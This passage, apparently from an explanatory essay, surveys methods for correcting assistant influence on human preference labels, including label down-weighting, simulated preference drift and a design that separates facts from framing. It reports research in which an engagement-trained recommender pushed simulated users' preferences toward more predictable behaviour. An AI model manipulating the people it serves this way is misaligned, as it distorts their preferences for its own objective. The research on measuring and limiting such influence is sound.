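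Suppose the model gives A a 90% probability and the label is B. If the label's weight w is 1, the label counts in full, and the model must account for an outcome to which it gave a 10% probability. At w = ½ the label carries no information, and at w = 0 it counts as a label for A. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

Luo and colleagues reversed 10–30% of the labels in a dataset and used the rest of the procedure to train a language model. The model's win rate did not fall as they reversed more labels, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on the clean labels. But if an assistant had biased most of the labels, the method would still tend to discount the labels it should keep. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the objective unchanged, so the method has to rely on an ordinary first fit to choose between the two directions.

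Finding every reversed label is infeasible. Luo and colleagues prove that it requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their condition, the margin must be a little over 9 on every pair for 10,000 comparisons with one label each. At that margin, fewer than one rater in 10,000 would disagree, so there would be no need for a reward model to judge the pair.

Counting labels that agree with the assistant at half weight would distort the result if the assistant had no effect on raters. Suppose the assistant always backs B and 62% of raters choose B. Halving those votes raises A's share from 38% to 55%, which looks like a sensible correction. But if the assistant had no effect and 62% chose A, the same rule would raise A's share to 77%. *TUR-DPO* (2026) states the general principle that a weight should ideally not depend on the label itself, once the features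 of the pair are known. It also warns against taking weights from the model being trained, because the model may then give more weight to answers it already favours and grow increasingly confident in them. Halving the weight of all assisted labels, whichever answer they favour, would follow the principle, but it requires a record of which labels were assisted, which these developers lack.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from the behaviour the developer wants. It estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's performance on different parts of a benchmark, works backwards to weights for the pairs that should reduce the reliance on surface cues, and retrains the model with them. This could weaken a preference for sheer length even if nobody knows where it came from. The method can't show whether the raters wanted long answers, so somebody has to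 decide that before choosing the target.

### How preferences would have drifted anyway

Every comparison so far has used a group of people who judge without the assistant. Such a group is easy to arrange for an hour of annotation, but hard to arrange for people who have used a chatbot or a news feed for years. Their tastes would have changed over those years even if they hadn't used it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed using a model to estimate that change.

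One method is to train a neural network on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences from their history and uses them to predict their next choice. The developer can then simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a different recommender. The baseline is a simulated recommender that shows items at random, and the changes that occur under it are called "natural preference shifts". The effect of a real recommender is the distance between the preferences it produces and those that develop under the random one.

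The researchers tested this on simulated users, because real preferences can't be observed directly. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards one spot, where their behaviour was easier to predict. The researchers then trained a second recommender whose objective also included how well its recommendations suited the users' initial and natural preferences. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the total over all three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

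These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the users change. When the researchers used the learned model for both training and evaluation, it still ranked the two recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's total, at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36. A developer could use such a model to compare systems, but not to measure the size of the harm.

The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the assistant's influence makes that kind of assumption doubtful. If people pick an item because the system recommended it warmly, a model that doesn't account for this will treat the choice as a preference. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, because a person who sees random videos for a year will also change. Kanwal and Tran, who use a similar comparison to limit a system's influence, say that the right baseline depends on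 a person's culture and stage of development. When preferences are hidden, they suggest measuring the difference in a fixed decision context. For a chatbot, that could mean asking long-term users and people who have used it little to compare the same pairs of answers without assistance. Unless use of the chatbot was randomly assigned, the two groups might have differed from the start.

### What each method costs, and telling information from framing

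The methods differ more in what they demand of raters than in computing cost.

| Method | Main cost | Does it separate information from framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before and after | Two judgements per item, plus an unassisted group | No |
| Judging before the advice | One extra judgement per item | No, though raters can be asked what changed their minds |
| Questioning assistant | Several minutes of conversation per item | No |
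| Asking again after a delay | A second session, which some raters will miss | Only weakly |
| Repeating and rewording | A few per cent more labels | Rewording does, if the facts stay the same |
| Random assistant with a separate term | Some labels with misleading help or none | Yes, if facts and emphasis vary separately |
| Choices that survive both frames | The same data, with many raters per kind of pair | Yes, if both frames contain the same facts |
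| Down-weighting | Very little | No |
| Modelling natural drift | Long histories and an assumed choice rule | No |

To learn whether an assistant told raters something useful, and not just how far it moved them, the developer has to vary the facts and the emphasis independently. In the ibuprofen example, one group could judge the two answers without help. Two other groups would see the kidney warning quoted from answer B. One of these groups would also read that A is more careful, and the other that B is more complete.

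Suppose 62% of unassisted raters choose A. Among raters who see the quotation, 50% choose A when the assistant praises A, and 30% do when it praises B. These two groups had the same facts, so the 20-point difference between them comes from emphasis. Their log-odds of choosing A are 0 and −0.85, with a midpoint of −0.42, or 40% for A. The unassisted log-odds are 0.49, so the quotation moved the margin by about 0.91 towards B, and each remark moved it a further 0.42 towards the response it praised. A developer who wants the preferences of informed raters without the assistant's slant would train on a margin of −0.42.

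This assumes that the two remarks are equally strong, which the developer could check by showing a fourth group the quotation without a remark. That group's labels would also be useful beyond this check, because its raters know the fact but have heard no opinion about it. Showing only the quotation is also close to the evidence-only assistance that worked best for new raters in DeepMind's experiments.

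The design can separate a given fact from a given emphasis, but it can't determine which facts raters should see. The quotation about kidneys is true and relevant, and it favours B. Quoting B's unqualified yes next to a leaflet's statement that the answer depends on the tablets would be just as true, but would favour A. The developer could show both, or ask a pharmacist which facts a patient needs, but any selection draws some attention to one side of the comparison.
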